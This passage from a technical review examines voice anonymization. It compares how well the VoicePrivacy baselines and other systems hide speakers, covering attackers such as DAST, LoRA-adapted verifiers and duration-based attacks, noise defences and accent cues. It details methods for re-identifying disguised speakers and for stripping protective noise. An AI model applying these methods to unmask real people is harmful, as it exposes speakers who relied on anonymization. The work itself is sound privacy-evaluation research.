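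The total can't exceed the amount of identifying information in the original voice, and nobody knows that amount well. *Estimating Uniqueness of I-Vector Representation of Human Voice* (2020) puts it at 37 to 75 bits for an older type of speaker embedding, well above 23. *Human Voice is Unique* (Singh and Raj, 2025) calculates that the chance of two people sharing a voice ranges from one in a few thousand to one in a septillion, depending on how finely one measures. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) disputes that voices are unique at all.

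The attacker must also know that the 46 utterances come from the same person. A phone call or a user account provides that link, even if the anonymizer gives every utterance a new pseudo-speaker. If the clips are anonymous and shuffled together, the attacker would first have to work out which ones come from the same speaker.

Attackers who do have the link benefit greatly from extra speech. When Garg and colleagues retrained their best audio attacker on disguised calls, its EER was 15.1% with five utterances on each side, 8.8% with ten and 7.0% with 15. The gains may shrink because later utterances partly repeat earlier ones.

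Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, attacked baselines B3 and B5 with recordings of 4,949 people. They measured how often the attacker's best match was the right person, with between 21 and 22,024 candidates. The attacker almost never found most of the speakers when given one utterance, but found most of them in every attempt when given five. Finding one person among 22,024 takes about 14.4 bits, or nearly 3 bits from each of five utterances, so half a bit per utterance is a cautious assumption for these two systems.

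Dufour and colleagues also found that who was at risk depended on the attacker. When they varied only the attacker's network, on average 39% of the names on either list of the most easily linked speakers appeared on both. A speaker who seems safe in one test may therefore be easy to link with a different network.

### Why a measured reduction still counts

The obvious reply is that nearly all security is judged by which attacks have failed. Nobody has proved that the ciphers used in online banking are unbreakable, but people trust them because experts have tried to break them for decades and failed. A failed attack is stronger evidence if it would probably have succeeded against a system that leaks. Suppose we start by giving a system a 50% chance of leaking. If an attack that would catch 90% of leaks finds nothing, that chance drops to about 9%. If the attack would catch only 20% of leaks,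 it drops to 44%. On this view, the mistake in 2019 would have been to trust the classification test, which was unlikely to expose the problem that the verification test exposed immediately.

Real attackers also have limited time, data and computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what a given observer can compute, and shows that it can be estimated reliably from data. This usable information is arguably more relevant to a privacy engineer than Shannon information, since information that no attacker can extract harms nobody. But processing data can increase its usable information, although it can't increase its Shannon information. An embedding that is useless to today's attacker could become useful once somebody publishes a better model, and others could then copy the attack with little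 effort.

Removal methods have improved too. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replace the single adversary with a measure of statistical dependence that, in theory, reaches zero only when the embedding and the unwanted trait are independent. In their tests on text embeddings, their method resisted nonlinear classifiers that defeated earlier methods. But estimating the measure from a finite sample requires assuming that any dependence is fairly smooth, so the method can't rule out every attack, though it rules out many more than a single adversary can.

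Making speakers much harder to identify can also be useful without a formal guarantee. Tura-Vecino, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Semantic Disentangled Privacy-preserving Speech Representation Learning*, built a speech codec at Amazon that uses gradient reversal. They acknowledge that reversal guarantees nothing for speakers outside the training data, so they also add noise during training. To test the codec, they ranked 7,974 people by how closely their disguised speech matched a disguised recording of the target. For half the targets, the average rank was 1,029 or worse, compared with about 1 for original recordings and 3,988 for guessing. Without noise in training, the figure was 495. However, the noise is switched off when the codec is used, so it gives the codec's output no formal guarantee.

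In *VoxTubeS*, Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi (2026) pooled 30 utterances from each of 1,000 speakers. The attacker linked every speaker correctly from the original speech, but only 1% to 17.5% after anonymization, depending on the method, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing.

These reductions are large, but neither study retrained its verifier on the disguised speech, and sceptics distrust such results most. However, sceptics can't treat every EER below 50% as evidence that some of the voice remains, since Franzreb and colleagues found that LibriSpeech readers can be re-identified from speech rebuilt from a transcript.

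A bank can replace a broken cipher and issue new keys, but people can't change their voices, and nobody can recall a recording that strangers have already copied. Future attacks therefore matter much more for a published speech archive than for a server that deletes each embedding seconds after transcribing it. For the server, passing a strong test against today's best attackers may be enough for its users.

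## How much the result depends on the attacker

B5, the baseline that quantizes speech-recognition features, has an EER of 48.9%, 34.3% or 19.2% on the same disguised recordings, depending on the attacker. At 48.9%, B5 looks almost perfect, but at 19.2% the attacker correctly matches about four in five same-speaker pairs. The attackers differ in what they know about the disguise, what speech they trained on and which model they use.

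### What knowing the disguise is worth

A toy example shows why knowledge matters so much. Suppose a company protects its stored speaker embeddings by rotating them all through the same angle, and suppose (3, 4) and (4, 3) come from two recordings of one person. Their cosine similarity is 0.96. A rotation of 90 degrees turns (4, 3) into (−3, 4). An ignorant attacker compares this with the unrotated (3, 4), gets a similarity of 0.28 and concludes that these are different people. A lazy-informed attacker rotates the known embedding too, which gives (−4, 3), and the similarity is 0.96 again. This works for any rotation R, because rotations preserve angles:

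cos(Ra, Rb) = cos(a, b)

The system gives no protection against an attacker who can run it, even though a test with an ignorant attacker would have made it look effective.

The attacker can also undo the rotation. An attacker who runs the system on d known embeddings, where d is the number of entries in each, can solve for R from the inputs and outputs, provided no input is a weighted sum of the others. For 512-number embeddings, 512 recordings are enough. The attacker can then recover the original embeddings and probe them for gender, emotion or anything else they contain.

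Real anonymizers are harder to reverse. B1, for example, averages 100 randomly drawn voices, and nobody can recover the original embedding from the average alone. But an attacker can link recordings without reversing the anonymization if one person's disguised recordings remain a little more similar to each other than to other people's.

A semi-informed attacker retrains the verifier to pick up that kind of likeness, and experiments by Arefeen and colleagues give an idea of how much the retraining helps. They trained one network design on ordinary speech and, separately, on the output of each anonymizer they attacked. In both cases, they anonymized the known recordings before comparison. Across seven systems, the EER was between 34% and 50% with ordinary training speech and between 17% and 27% with anonymized training speech. For B5, the EER fell from 48.9% to 22.8%.

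Some of that drop may come from the choice of recordings rather than the disguise. The ordinary speech came from VoxCeleb, a collection of online celebrity videos, while the disguised speech came from audiobooks, as did the test recordings. Still, the gap is too large to ignore, and anyone who can run the anonymizer can close it.

### The Attacker Challenge

Even the semi-informed attacker of 2024 was fairly basic. It used only filterbank features, a fixed network and untuned settings, and it trained only on the output of the system it was attacking. The organizers knew this and held a second competition in which teams built attackers. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2024), lists seven targets: the baselines B3, B4 and B5, and four entries to the 2024 challenge that had reached an EER of 40%. The organizers left out pure cascades,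 so the competition did not test systems such as T8-1.

Teams received disguised test recordings, original and disguised versions of the known recordings and training speech, and a description of each system. They could also use dozens of public datasets and pretrained models. Unlike a real attacker, they could use only the two sides of the pair they were scoring when it came to test recordings, so they couldn't look for patterns across the whole test collection.

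*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven teams made 55 submissions and that the best attackers lowered the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points, or 25% to 44% in relative terms.

One team had the best attacker for six of the seven systems. It took a ResNet34 speaker verification model, already trained on ordinary speech, and adapted it to each anonymizer with LoRA, a cheap method of retraining. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction to it:

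W′ = W + BA

If W is a 512 × 512 matrix, it contains 262,144 numbers. If B is 512 × 8 and A is 8 × 512, the correction has only 8,192 numbers to train. The model therefore keeps most of what it had already learned about voices, whereas the official attacker had to learn everything from disguised speech.

The other winning team attacked T8-5, the Johns Hopkins mixture of cascade and voice conversion. The attackers trained their embedding network on several datasets and replaced cosine similarity with PLDA, a scoring model that learns how much embeddings vary within one person and between people. Other successful teams used wav2vec 2.0 features or fine-tuned a different pretrained speaker model.

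The table compares the official attacker with the best challenge entries and two later attackers. *VoxATtack* (2025) uses the words as well as the sound. Arefeen and colleagues built the other, DAST, and compiled the figures, which all use the same-gender pairs of the 2024 test.

| System | 2024 attacker | Best challenge entry | VoxATtack | DAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 27.3% | 20.5% | 19.9% | 15.7% |
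| B4 | 30.3% | 19.6% | 18.4% | 13.8% |
| B5 | 34.3% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 19.2% |
| T8-5 | 41.3% | 26.4% | 28.7% | 25.9% |
| T10-2 | 40.4% | 22.5% | 25.1% | 7.0% |
| T12-5 | 42.8% | 25.6% | 30.3% | 18.9% |
| T25-1 | 42.1% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 20.8% |

The table also resolves a contradiction in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, by Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026). In one passage, they put all seven systems at or above 20% after the Attacker Challenge, which is correct except for B4, which fell just below. In their conclusion, they write that attacks brought the four leading systems below 20%, but those systems ended between 22.5% and 27.8%. DAST later pushed two of them, T10-2 and T12-5, below 20%, while T8-5 and T25-1 are still above it.

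The ranking changed too. T12-5 is B5 with a smoother pitch curve, and by the 2024 score, smoothing seemed to add more than eight percentage points of protection. Against the best challenge entry, the two systems are 0.1 points apart, and against DAST, T12-5 is slightly worse than B5. The smoothing evidently hindered one verifier without removing much that identifies the speaker. A developer who relied on the 2024 score would have altered everyone's intonation with almost no gain in privacy.

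The organizers define a system's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves:

EER(system) = min EER(system, attacker)

where the minimum runs over all attackers. Nobody can test all of them, so every published EER is an upper limit on this quantity. A new attacker can lower the limit but can never raise it. One practical response is to test with several attackers, as *VoxAnon* (2026) does. It pairs four attackers with three anonymizers and with undisguised speech, sixteen combinations in all.

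### Learning from other people's disguises

DAST has the lowest EER for every system in the table. Its network has two streams. One takes filterbank features, and the other takes a weighted sum of the embeddings from all 24 Transformer layers of WavLM Large. Each stream passes through its own ECAPA-TDNN encoder, and the network then multiplies the two results entry by entry:

F = F_WavLM ⊙ F_filterbank

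Multiplication lets one stream amplify or weaken the other. If an entry in the WavLM stream is close to zero, even a large matching filterbank entry contributes almost nothing. The network pools the product over time to get one embedding for the whole recording.

WavLM accounts for much of the improvement. When Arefeen and colleagues replaced filterbank features with WavLM features and trained only on each anonymizer's output, the EER fell by 7 to 17 percentage points. On most systems, this attack was already about as good as the best challenge entry. Network size may explain part of the gain, because the filterbank figures match those of the official attacker, whose network has half as many channels. Adding the filterbank stream back helped greatly only with T8-5, where the EER fell from 34.4% to 27.2%.

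The rest of the improvement comes from training in three stages.

1. The network learns to recognize 5,944 VoxCeleb speakers from ordinary speech.
2. It trains on 2.6 million voice-converted recordings, about 9,000 hours in total. Eight conversion systems made these by giving LibriSpeech readers the voices of VoxCeleb speakers, and the network has to identify the original reader.
3. It trains on the output of the anonymizer under attack.

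The second stage relies on most anonymizers being voice converters used for a different purpose. Each converter distorts speech in its own way, so only cues that survive conversion in general help with all eight. A network that has learned those cues starts with an advantage against an anonymizer it has not been trained on.

The table shows how much each stage contributed for B5 and for T10-2, which is built on a neural audio codec.

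| Training speech | B5 | T10-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| Voice-converted | 28.7% | 8.5% |
| The anonymizer's own output | 22.8% | 24.7% |
| Ordinary, then voice-converted | 27.3% | 8.3% |
| Ordinary, then the anonymizer's own output | 24.3% | 30.1% |
| All three | 19.2% | 7.0% |

The network was trained only on ordinary and voice-converted speech, with no output from the seven systems, yet it beat the official 2024 attacker on all of them. By the usual labels, the network is a lazy-informed attacker and the official one is semi-informed, so the labels don't rank attackers by strength. A developer could keep an anonymizer's training output secret and still face a stronger attack than the official test includes.

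One of the eight converters uses nearest-neighbour conversion, which T8-5 also uses for some of its recordings, although Arefeen and colleagues describe the converters as entirely separate from the seven anonymizers. The overlap doesn't seem to have helped the attack much, since T8-5 held up better against DAST than any other system did.

The third stage needs little speech. With a tenth of the usual training recordings, roughly 36 hours of speech, DAST beat all the earlier attackers on six of the seven systems. On the seventh, T8-5, it fell short by less than 0.2 percentage points. An attacker who can run an anonymizer only for a short time, or who pays for each recording, can therefore mount nearly the full attack.

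### When the test itself misleads

T10-2's EER fell much further than those of the other systems, from 40.4% to 7.0%. At 40.4%, an attacker would miss about 402 of the 997 same-speaker pairs, and only one in 15 declared matches would be correct. At 7.0%, the attacker would miss about 70 pairs, and about two in five declared matches would be correct. The undisguised recordings have an EER of 4.6%, so T10-2 hides very little of the speaker's identity from this attacker.

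Arefeen and colleagues suggest that some of the voice-converted training speech was made with methods similar to T10-2's. That could explain why such speech helps so much, but not why training on T10-2's own output works so badly. For every other system, a network trained only on the system's own output did better than one trained only on ordinary and voice-converted speech, but for T10-2 it did 16 percentage points worse.

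A better explanation may be the rule that T10-2's team broke in 2024, which could have trained the verifier to rely on the wrong cues. The results in the table are consistent with this. Pretraining on ordinary speech and then training on T10-2's output gave an EER of 30.1%, a weaker attack than training without the pretraining. The network trained only on ordinary speech, at 34.4%, still did better than the official attacker. No experiment has isolated the cause, but the published 40.4% was clearly due much more to a weak attacker than to a good disguise.

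This kind of error is easy to make because the people who design an anonymizer usually also train the attacker. A bug or a mismatch in the training speech makes their own system look better, so they have little reason to look for it. *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation* (2025) gives examples from published work. The worst overstated performance by a relative 74%, which would turn a true EER of 20% into a reported 35%. The paper's add-on to the 2024 evaluation software checks for such errors and flagged all the cases identified in the paper.

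### The standard attacker of 2026

The VoicePrivacy organizers based their 2026 attacker on DAST and kept its two streams and voice-converted training speech. Miao and colleagues describe the ECAPA-TDNN part as starting from random weights, so the attacker appears to skip DAST's first stage.

| Recordings | 2024 attacker, same-gender pairs | DAST, same-gender pairs | 2026 attacker, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
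| Original | 4.59% | – | 3.91% |
| B3 | 27.32% | 15.67% | 16.85% |
| B4 | 30.26% | 13.81% | 14.33% |
| B5 | 34.34% | 19.22% | 21.28% |

The 2024 and 2026 columns differ in the test as well as the attacker. The 2026 test adds about 20,000 pairs of one woman and one man, and it uses a single threshold for everybody, whereas the 2024 test averaged separate results for women and men. The mixed pairs could lower the EER, because they are easy to reject if the disguise leaves the speaker's gender audible. The single threshold could raise it, because it can suit one gender better than the other.

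The apparent loss of privacy probably comes mostly from better attacks rather than from the new pairs. On the old pairs, DAST's EERs for the three baselines are within about two percentage points of the 2026 figures, while the 2024 attacker's are 10 to 16 points higher.

B5 has dropped from the challenge's 30% privacy group to its 20% group, and B4 from the 30% group to the 10% group, though neither system has changed. B2, the baseline that only shifts the resonances of the voice, has an EER of 4.7%, which is too low for any group. The organizers published these figures in March 2026, before the end-of-June deadline for teams to submit their own systems.

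Even large differences in EER may understate the advantage of informed attackers. Someone making an accusation wants almost no false matches, far fewer than occur at the threshold where the EER is measured. *VoxGuard*, a framework for testing speech privacy, found that informed attackers were orders of magnitude stronger when false matches had to be that rare, even where EERs were similar.

### Noise as a defence

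A semi-informed attacker needs recordings of the target's ordinary voice, perhaps from social media, and must run them through the anonymizer before comparing them with the anonymized speech. To disrupt this attack, Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, add faint noise to the public recordings so that the anonymizer garbles them.

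The method exploits quantization. B4 and B5 both replace each frame embedding with an entry from a fixed list. Suppose the list again holds (1, 2) and (3, 1), and a frame at (1.1, 2.0) becomes (1, 2). If noise in the recording moves the frame to (2.4, 1.4), its nearest entry is (3, 1), and the synthesizer produces the wrong sound. Panariello and colleagues search for noise δ that moves the frames as far as possible:

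maximize (1/T) Σ ‖hₜ − hₜ^δ‖₁

where hₜ is the embedding of frame t, hₜ^δ is the same frame's embedding after adding the noise, and the double bars add up the absolute differences between their entries. The search stops after 700 steps, or earlier if 95% of the frames have changed entry. A limit ε controls how strong the noise can get.

The table gives the EER of the 2026 attacker when the known recordings contain this noise. The WER columns show how well a recognizer transcribes the noisy public recordings before anonymization.

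| Noise limit ε | EER, B4 | EER, B5 | WER, noise for B4 | WER, noise for B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 14.3% | 21.3% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 20.0% | 26.3% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 30.6% | 37.3% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 44.5% | 47.4% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| No limit | 45.1% | 46.6% | 29.6% | 2.6% |

With a limit of 0.3, the noise brings both systems close to 50% without targeting any particular verifier, and it works equally well against the 2024 attacker. The high WER for B4 without a limit may be specific to one recognizer, since another had a WER of 6.6% on the same recordings. The defence can also help people whose disguised speech is already public, because it changes only the recordings that an attacker would compare with that speech.

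But these results are for an attacker who doesn't know about the noise or doesn't try to remove it. Using B4, Panariello and colleagues also tested an attacker who does both. Most cleaning methods damaged the speech as well as the noise and left the EER at 20% or more. A method called DAP, which uses a generative model trained on speech with adversarial noise, removed almost all of the protection at every noise limit up to 0.3. Panariello and colleagues point out that the attack still takes more effort with cleaning, but an attacker who has the software can reuse it on every target.

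More basically, the defence works only if the attacker has no clean recording of the target, and a single old voice message could be enough to defeat it. The defender also has to compute the noise for a particular anonymizer, so a person posting a video today would need to know which system will disguise their voice later.

Other researchers instead add noise to the speech they want to protect. The noise misleads a speaker verifier, but a human listener still hears the same person, so it disguises the speaker much less than a new voice would. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well an attacker can remove the noise.

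Two methods produced the noise. One optimizes it separately for each recording over many small steps, and the other trains a neural network to produce it in a single pass. The table gives EERs for men and women on LibriSpeech, where the known recordings are undisguised. "Same verifier" means the model the noise was designed to fool.

| Noise | What the attacker does | Same verifier, men / women | Different verifier, men / women |
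|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.2% / 1.6% | 1.2% / 2.2% |
| Optimized for each recording | Nothing | 56.7% / 53.7% | 18.0% / 18.9% |
| Optimized for each recording | Adds random noise | 13.0% / 15.2% | 5.9% / 7.2% |
| Optimized for each recording | Trains a remover | 30.7% / 31.3% | 5.5% / 7.6% |
| Made by a network | Nothing | 24.0% / 22.1% | 14.6% / 14.0% |
| Made by a network | Trains a remover | 1.5% / 2.3% | 1.3% / 3.2% |

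The first attack, switching to a different verifier, needs no knowledge and cuts the EER for optimized noise from over 50% to about 18%, because the noise exploits weaknesses of one model that another model only partly shares. Adding ordinary random noise then lowers the EER to 6% or 7%. Chen and colleagues judge removal mainly by whether it restores the original sound. Random noise makes the result worse by that standard, but this doesn't matter to an attacker who only wants to identify the speaker.

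An attacker who can run the protection system can protect many of their own recordings, then train a neural network to turn each protected version back into the original. When the protection is noise generated by a neural network, this attack brings the equal error rate (EER) close to that of unprotected speech.

Chen and colleagues also tested a "well-informed" remover, which restored the original recordings almost perfectly. The EERs returned to exactly 1.2% and 1.6% with the verifier that the noise was designed to fool. The researchers had trained this remover jointly with the network that makes the noise, which made the noise easier for it to undo. A defender might want such a pair so that a court or the speaker could recover the original voice. An outsider would have to train a remover separately, as in the last row of the table, but that is already enough to re-identify almost everyone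 in this test.

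## Whether rhythm, pitch and accent still identify a speaker

When a retrained verifier recognizes disguised speakers, its success doesn't show which cues it used. The manner of speaking is an obvious candidate, because most anonymizers replace the timbre (the sound quality that distinguishes two voices singing the same note) and keep much of the rest. Tomashenko and colleagues point out in their 2024 study of speech timing that all the baselines of the 2024 challenge preserve the speaker's pace and the length of each speech sound.

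### How long each sound lasts

People differ in how fast they talk and also in which sounds they hold. The attack in the 2024 study uses only average lengths. It takes two sets of recordings, computes the mean duration of each of N speech sounds in both, and measures

distance = 1 − (1/N) Σ min(μₖ/νₖ, νₖ/μₖ)

where μₖ and νₖ are the mean durations of sound k in the two sets. Suppose one set averages 100 milliseconds for "ah" and 80 for "s", and another averages 90 and 80. The ratios are 0.9 and 1, so the distance is 0.05. A third set with averages of 70 and 100 has ratios of 0.7 and 0.8 to the first, and a distance of 0.25. The first two sets are more likely to come from the same person.

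Tomashenko and colleagues tried this on undisguised recordings of 2,338 LibriSpeech readers. They compared it with an attack that used only speaking rate, and with one in which they first stretched or compressed every recording to the same average pace. The table gives EERs, and its last two columns use the best of five settings.

| Recordings on each side | Speaking rate only | Sound durations | Sound durations at equal pace |
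|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.6% | 38.9% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 22.1% | 13.6% | 19.9% |
| 60 | 11.8% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

With sixty recordings, or about 12 minutes of speech, simple arithmetic on sound durations identifies readers very well. Giving everyone the same pace does little to hide their identities, because someone who draws out vowels relative to other sounds does so at any speed.

Averages don't capture context, though. A speaker may stretch a vowel before a pause and shorten the same vowel in mid-sentence. In their 2025 study, Tomashenko and colleagues therefore kept every sound in order. They represented each one as a list of 336 numbers, one for each combination of sound, stress and position in the word. The entry for the matching combination held the sound's length in frames, and the rest were zero. They trained an ECAPA-TDNN network to identify the speaker from this sequence and took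 a 128-number embedding from its last hidden layer. To keep the network from memorizing whole sentences, they trained it on stretches of 32 to 256 sounds with random starting points.

The network was trained only on original speech. The next table shows its EERs on original recordings and on the output of B3, which copies the original durations. The last column shows EERs for a conventional attacker that used filterbank features and was trained on B3's output.

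| Recordings on each side | Durations, original speech | Durations, B3 | Filterbanks, B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.2% | 30.0% | 22.9% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| 8 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 2.0% |

Even with eight recordings, the averaging method had an EER of 26% on both kinds of speech, so context helps a lot. The duration attack also nearly matches the conventional one, although it doesn't use the sound of the voice. An attacker with 16 known recordings but only one protected recording gets an EER of 16.6%.

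These results make the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because Tomashenko and colleagues used exact transcripts to find where each sound begins and ends. They point out that the verifier needs no retraining for a new anonymizer, but the software that located the sounds in B3's output had been trained on B3's output.

The network's input includes the sequence of sounds the speaker made as well as their durations, and Franzreb and colleagues found that this sequence alone can help to identify LibriSpeech readers. Some of the improvement over averages may therefore come from wording. The 2024 study gives better evidence that timing itself matters, because its averaging method worked far better on B3 than on the cascade T8-1, which discards the original durations. Both systems keep the wording, so wording can't easily explain the difference.

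### Training a verifier to ignore timbre

To test how well timing and other non-timbral cues together identify a speaker, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, in *The influence of non-timbral cues in voice anonymisation and evaluation* (2025), converted more than a million VoxCeleb recordings into voices picked at random from 99 people. The converter keeps the output synchronized with the original, which preserves rhythm and pace. They then trained WavLM to identify the original speakers. Because timbre no longer indicates who is speaking, the network has to rely on prosody, accent, speaking style and whatever else the conversion leaves.

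This verifier had an EER of 7.8% on undisguised speech, compared with 0.4% for the same design trained on ordinary recordings. The manner of speaking is a weaker cue than the whole voice, but strong enough to identify most people in the test.

The next table shows the verifiers' results on anonymized speech. The attacker is lazy-informed in the first three result columns and semi-informed in the last two.

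| System | Ordinary training | Converted VoxCeleb | Converted LibriSpeech | Ordinary, retrained | Converted VoxCeleb, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 44.8% | 34.7% | 28.1% | 17.5% | 17.4% |
| B4 | 44.5% | 32.0% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 14.8% |
| B5 | 48.7% | 42.0% | 38.3% | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| T10-2 | 34.7% | 22.1% | 14.4% | 32.2% | 29.2% |
| T25-1 | 48.9% | 44.1% | 37.6% | 24.1% | 27.9% |

The verifier that learned to ignore timbre does better on every system without retraining, but its advantage disappears on the baselines after retraining. Bakari and colleagues infer that a network retrained on disguised speech learns to use the same surviving cues by itself. That seems right, and it suggests that much of what a semi-informed attacker uses is the manner of speaking. The results don't prove this, because some of the original timbre may survive the conversion, as Bakari and colleagues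 acknowledge. The verifier trained on converted LibriSpeech may also have learned to exploit the wording of audiobooks.

The paper's headline figure, that the official test overstates B5's EER by 32%, compares the official 34% with about 23% for a retrained WavLM verifier that had started from ordinary speech. The lower EER comes from a better network, not from training it to ignore timbre.

They also suggest that T10-2 may be particularly good at hiding the manner of speaking, since it is the only system on which a rival attacker beat theirs. But in their own results, a verifier not trained on T10-2's output reached an EER of 14.4%, the lowest in the table. Retraining on that output made the attack much worse, which fits the earlier suspicion that the team's training speech was faulty.

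### Combining the cues

An attacker can combine cues from a speaker's voice and manner of speaking. In *PPX-Anon*, their entry to the Attacker Challenge, Thebaud, Mehlman and colleagues (2025) extract x-vectors, a pitch representation and a prosody embedding from the disguised speech, then fuse the three before comparing speakers. They expect the combination to work more reliably across different voice converters, because a converter that hides one cue may leave another. An attacker can also tune the combination to the weaknesses of a particular anonymizer.

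The contribution of each cue is harder to determine. Durations can identify speakers almost by themselves if the attacker has several recordings. Pitch seems to add less once the attacker has other cues, since altering the pitch curve did not improve the privacy of Champion's complete system. Garg and colleagues' gain on disguised phone calls came from pitch and timing together, so it doesn't show what either adds alone. Bakari and colleagues call how much each cue contributes an open question.

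### Accent

Accent could help a lot in identifying a speaker when few candidates share it. If one caller in a hundred has a Scottish accent, hearing it narrows 5,000 possible callers to 50. *Identity Leakage Through Accent Cues in Voice Anonymisation* (Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accents survive anonymization and whether they help re-identify people.

They used GenAID, an accent classifier trained to limit how well it recognizes individual speakers. For the accent tests, they anonymized 1,300 English recordings by 130 people, with ten people for each of 13 accents. They used GenAID to classify the accent of each recording and measured how well its embeddings separate same-accent pairs from different-accent pairs. For speaker verification, they compared GenAID's embeddings of the LibriSpeech test recordings with those of their earlier verifier, which was trained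 on converted VoxCeleb speech.

One of the systems, B4*, is a variant of B4 with a different vocoder, the component that turns codes into sound. This vocoder also receives the sentence's text, character by character, which encourages standard pronunciation. All EERs in the table are for a lazy-informed attacker.

| System | Accent named correctly | EER, same accent or not | Speaker EER, GenAID | Speaker EER, earlier verifier |
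|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 9.8% | 50.6% | 44.1% | 34.7% |
| B4 | 27.9% | 38.8% | 44.2% | 32.0% |
| B4* | 18.4% | 43.4% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| B5 | 7.7% | 49.9% | 48.3% | 42.0% |

Before anonymization, GenAID classified 56.8% of accents correctly, compared with 7.7% for random guessing. Of the anonymization systems, B5 hides accents from this classifier completely, B3 hides them almost completely, and B4 leaves a good deal of accent information detectable.

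The speaker results don't support Bakari and colleagues' conclusion that accent appears to be the dominant surviving cue for some systems. GenAID's embeddings barely beat guessing for the systems in the table, and the earlier verifier does better on all of them. B3 is the clearest case, since its output has almost no recognizable accent but still reveals more about the speaker than B5's. The original timing is a likelier cause of the remaining leakage. However, GenAID's training works against recognizing individuals, and LibriSpeech may contain too little accent variety for a fair test.

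The evidence from B4 and B4* is mixed on whether changing the accent reduces the leak. The earlier verifier's EER rose from 32.0% to 38.6%, a useful gain, but GenAID's hardly changed. B4* changes both the vocoder and its input, so the improvement may not come from the accent change. The study's summary presents a more favorable picture, with a 68% drop in accent recognition and an 11% improvement in anonymization. But the 68% is relative to original speech, and B4 already achieves a 51% drop without the accent change. The 11% refers to telling accents apart, not people. The study also didn't test a semi-informed attacker, who might well regain some accuracy by retraining on anonymized speech.

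Protection may differ between accents. After B4, GenAID still identified the accent in 62% of recordings by speakers with English accents, compared with 12% for Irish accents. The study also describes B5 as unfair to North Americans, because GenAID identified the accent in 56% of Canadian recordings and in none from most other groups. This argument is weaker, because if B5 makes nearly everyone sound Canadian, the classifier will label Canadians correctly even if no trace of their original accents remains.

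### What changing the pitch costs

The simplest defence is to alter the pitch. B3 scales the pitch randomly, which removes much of the emotional information. An emotion classifier scores 36.3% on its output, compared with 71% on original speech, yet attacks that use durations alone still defeat it. Smoothing B5's pitch curve also seemed to help until it was tested against stronger attackers. With Bakari and colleagues' retrained WavLM verifier, the EER is 23.9% with smoothing and 22.5% without it.

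Ulgen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DiffAnon*, built a system with an adjustable amount of the original prosody, so other differences between systems don't confuse the comparison. It generates speech by removing noise in 100 steps. At each step, the model makes one prediction x₀ without the original prosody and another, x₁, with it, and combines them as

x = x₀ + w(x₁ − x₀)

The system uses all of the original prosody when w = 1 and none of it when w = 0. The prosody features describe pitch, loudness and which frames are voiced. The table also includes a version that shifts the average pitch before extracting these features. UAR is the emotion score, and the attackers are those of 2024.

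| Setting | EER, lazy-informed | EER, semi-informed | WER | UAR | Pitch correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 33.1% | 14.5% | 4.6% | 50.8% | 0.76 |
| w = 1, average pitch shifted | 36.4% | 14.7% | 4.9% | 49.4% | 0.73 |
| w = 0.5 | 36.4% | 17.2% | 5.0% | 48.9% | 0.68 |
| w = 0 | 42.4% | 20.7% | 5.6% | 45.2% | 0.62 |

Shifting the average pitch gives almost no protection against an attacker who retrains. Ignoring the prosody features altogether raises the semi-informed EER by about six percentage points, but it also adds one word error per hundred words and lowers emotion recognition by nearly six points.

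Switching off the prosody input (w = 0) evidently doesn't remove all the prosody, since the pitch of the output still follows the original fairly closely. Some of this correlation arises because any natural reading of a sentence rises and falls in similar places. The system also keeps frame-by-frame content codes, which preserve the timing and may carry traces of the pitch. The correlation is a rough measure, and Tomashenko and colleagues report that the VoicePrivacy organizers dropped it in 2024 because they considered it not informative or reliable enough.

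### What replacing the durations costs

Two recent systems replace the timing as well. *Private kNN-VC* (Franzreb, Das and colleagues, 2025) starts from nearest-neighbour voice conversion, which hides speakers poorly, presumably because it keeps their prosody. The new system predicts new durations for the speech sounds. It also groups the target speaker's frames by sound and uses only each group's average, so the output can't reproduce the original speaker's way of pronouncing a vowel.

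*Joint Timbral and Non-Timbral Speaker Anonymisation* (Bakari, Le Blouch et al., 2026) instead reduces speech to a sequence of 20-millisecond units, drawn from a set of 200. It removes the original timing by collapsing repeats, so that units 20, 20, 20, 11, 25, 25 become 20, 11, 25. A second network then predicts how many times to repeat each unit, and a vocoder produces the new voice. The paper also tests the system with the original repeats left in, which isolates the effect of timing.

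The vocoder has two versions. One represents the target voice with an ECAPA-TDNN embedding, and the other uses an embedding from the verifier trained on converted speech, called a "manner embedding" in the table. The EERs are for that verifier. Naturalness is an automatic estimate of listeners' ratings out of 5, and original recordings score 4.11.

| System | EER, lazy-informed | EER, semi-informed | WER | Naturalness |
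|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 17.6% | 5.9% | 2.8% | 3.80 |
| Private kNN-VC | 43.9% | 18.6% | 5.6% | 2.62 |
| Units, manner embedding, original timing | 33.6% | 22.6% | 4.5% | 3.59 |
| Units, manner embedding, new timing | 42.3% | 24.6% | 7.4% | 3.63 |
| Units, ECAPA-TDNN, original timing | 33.9% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 3.30 |
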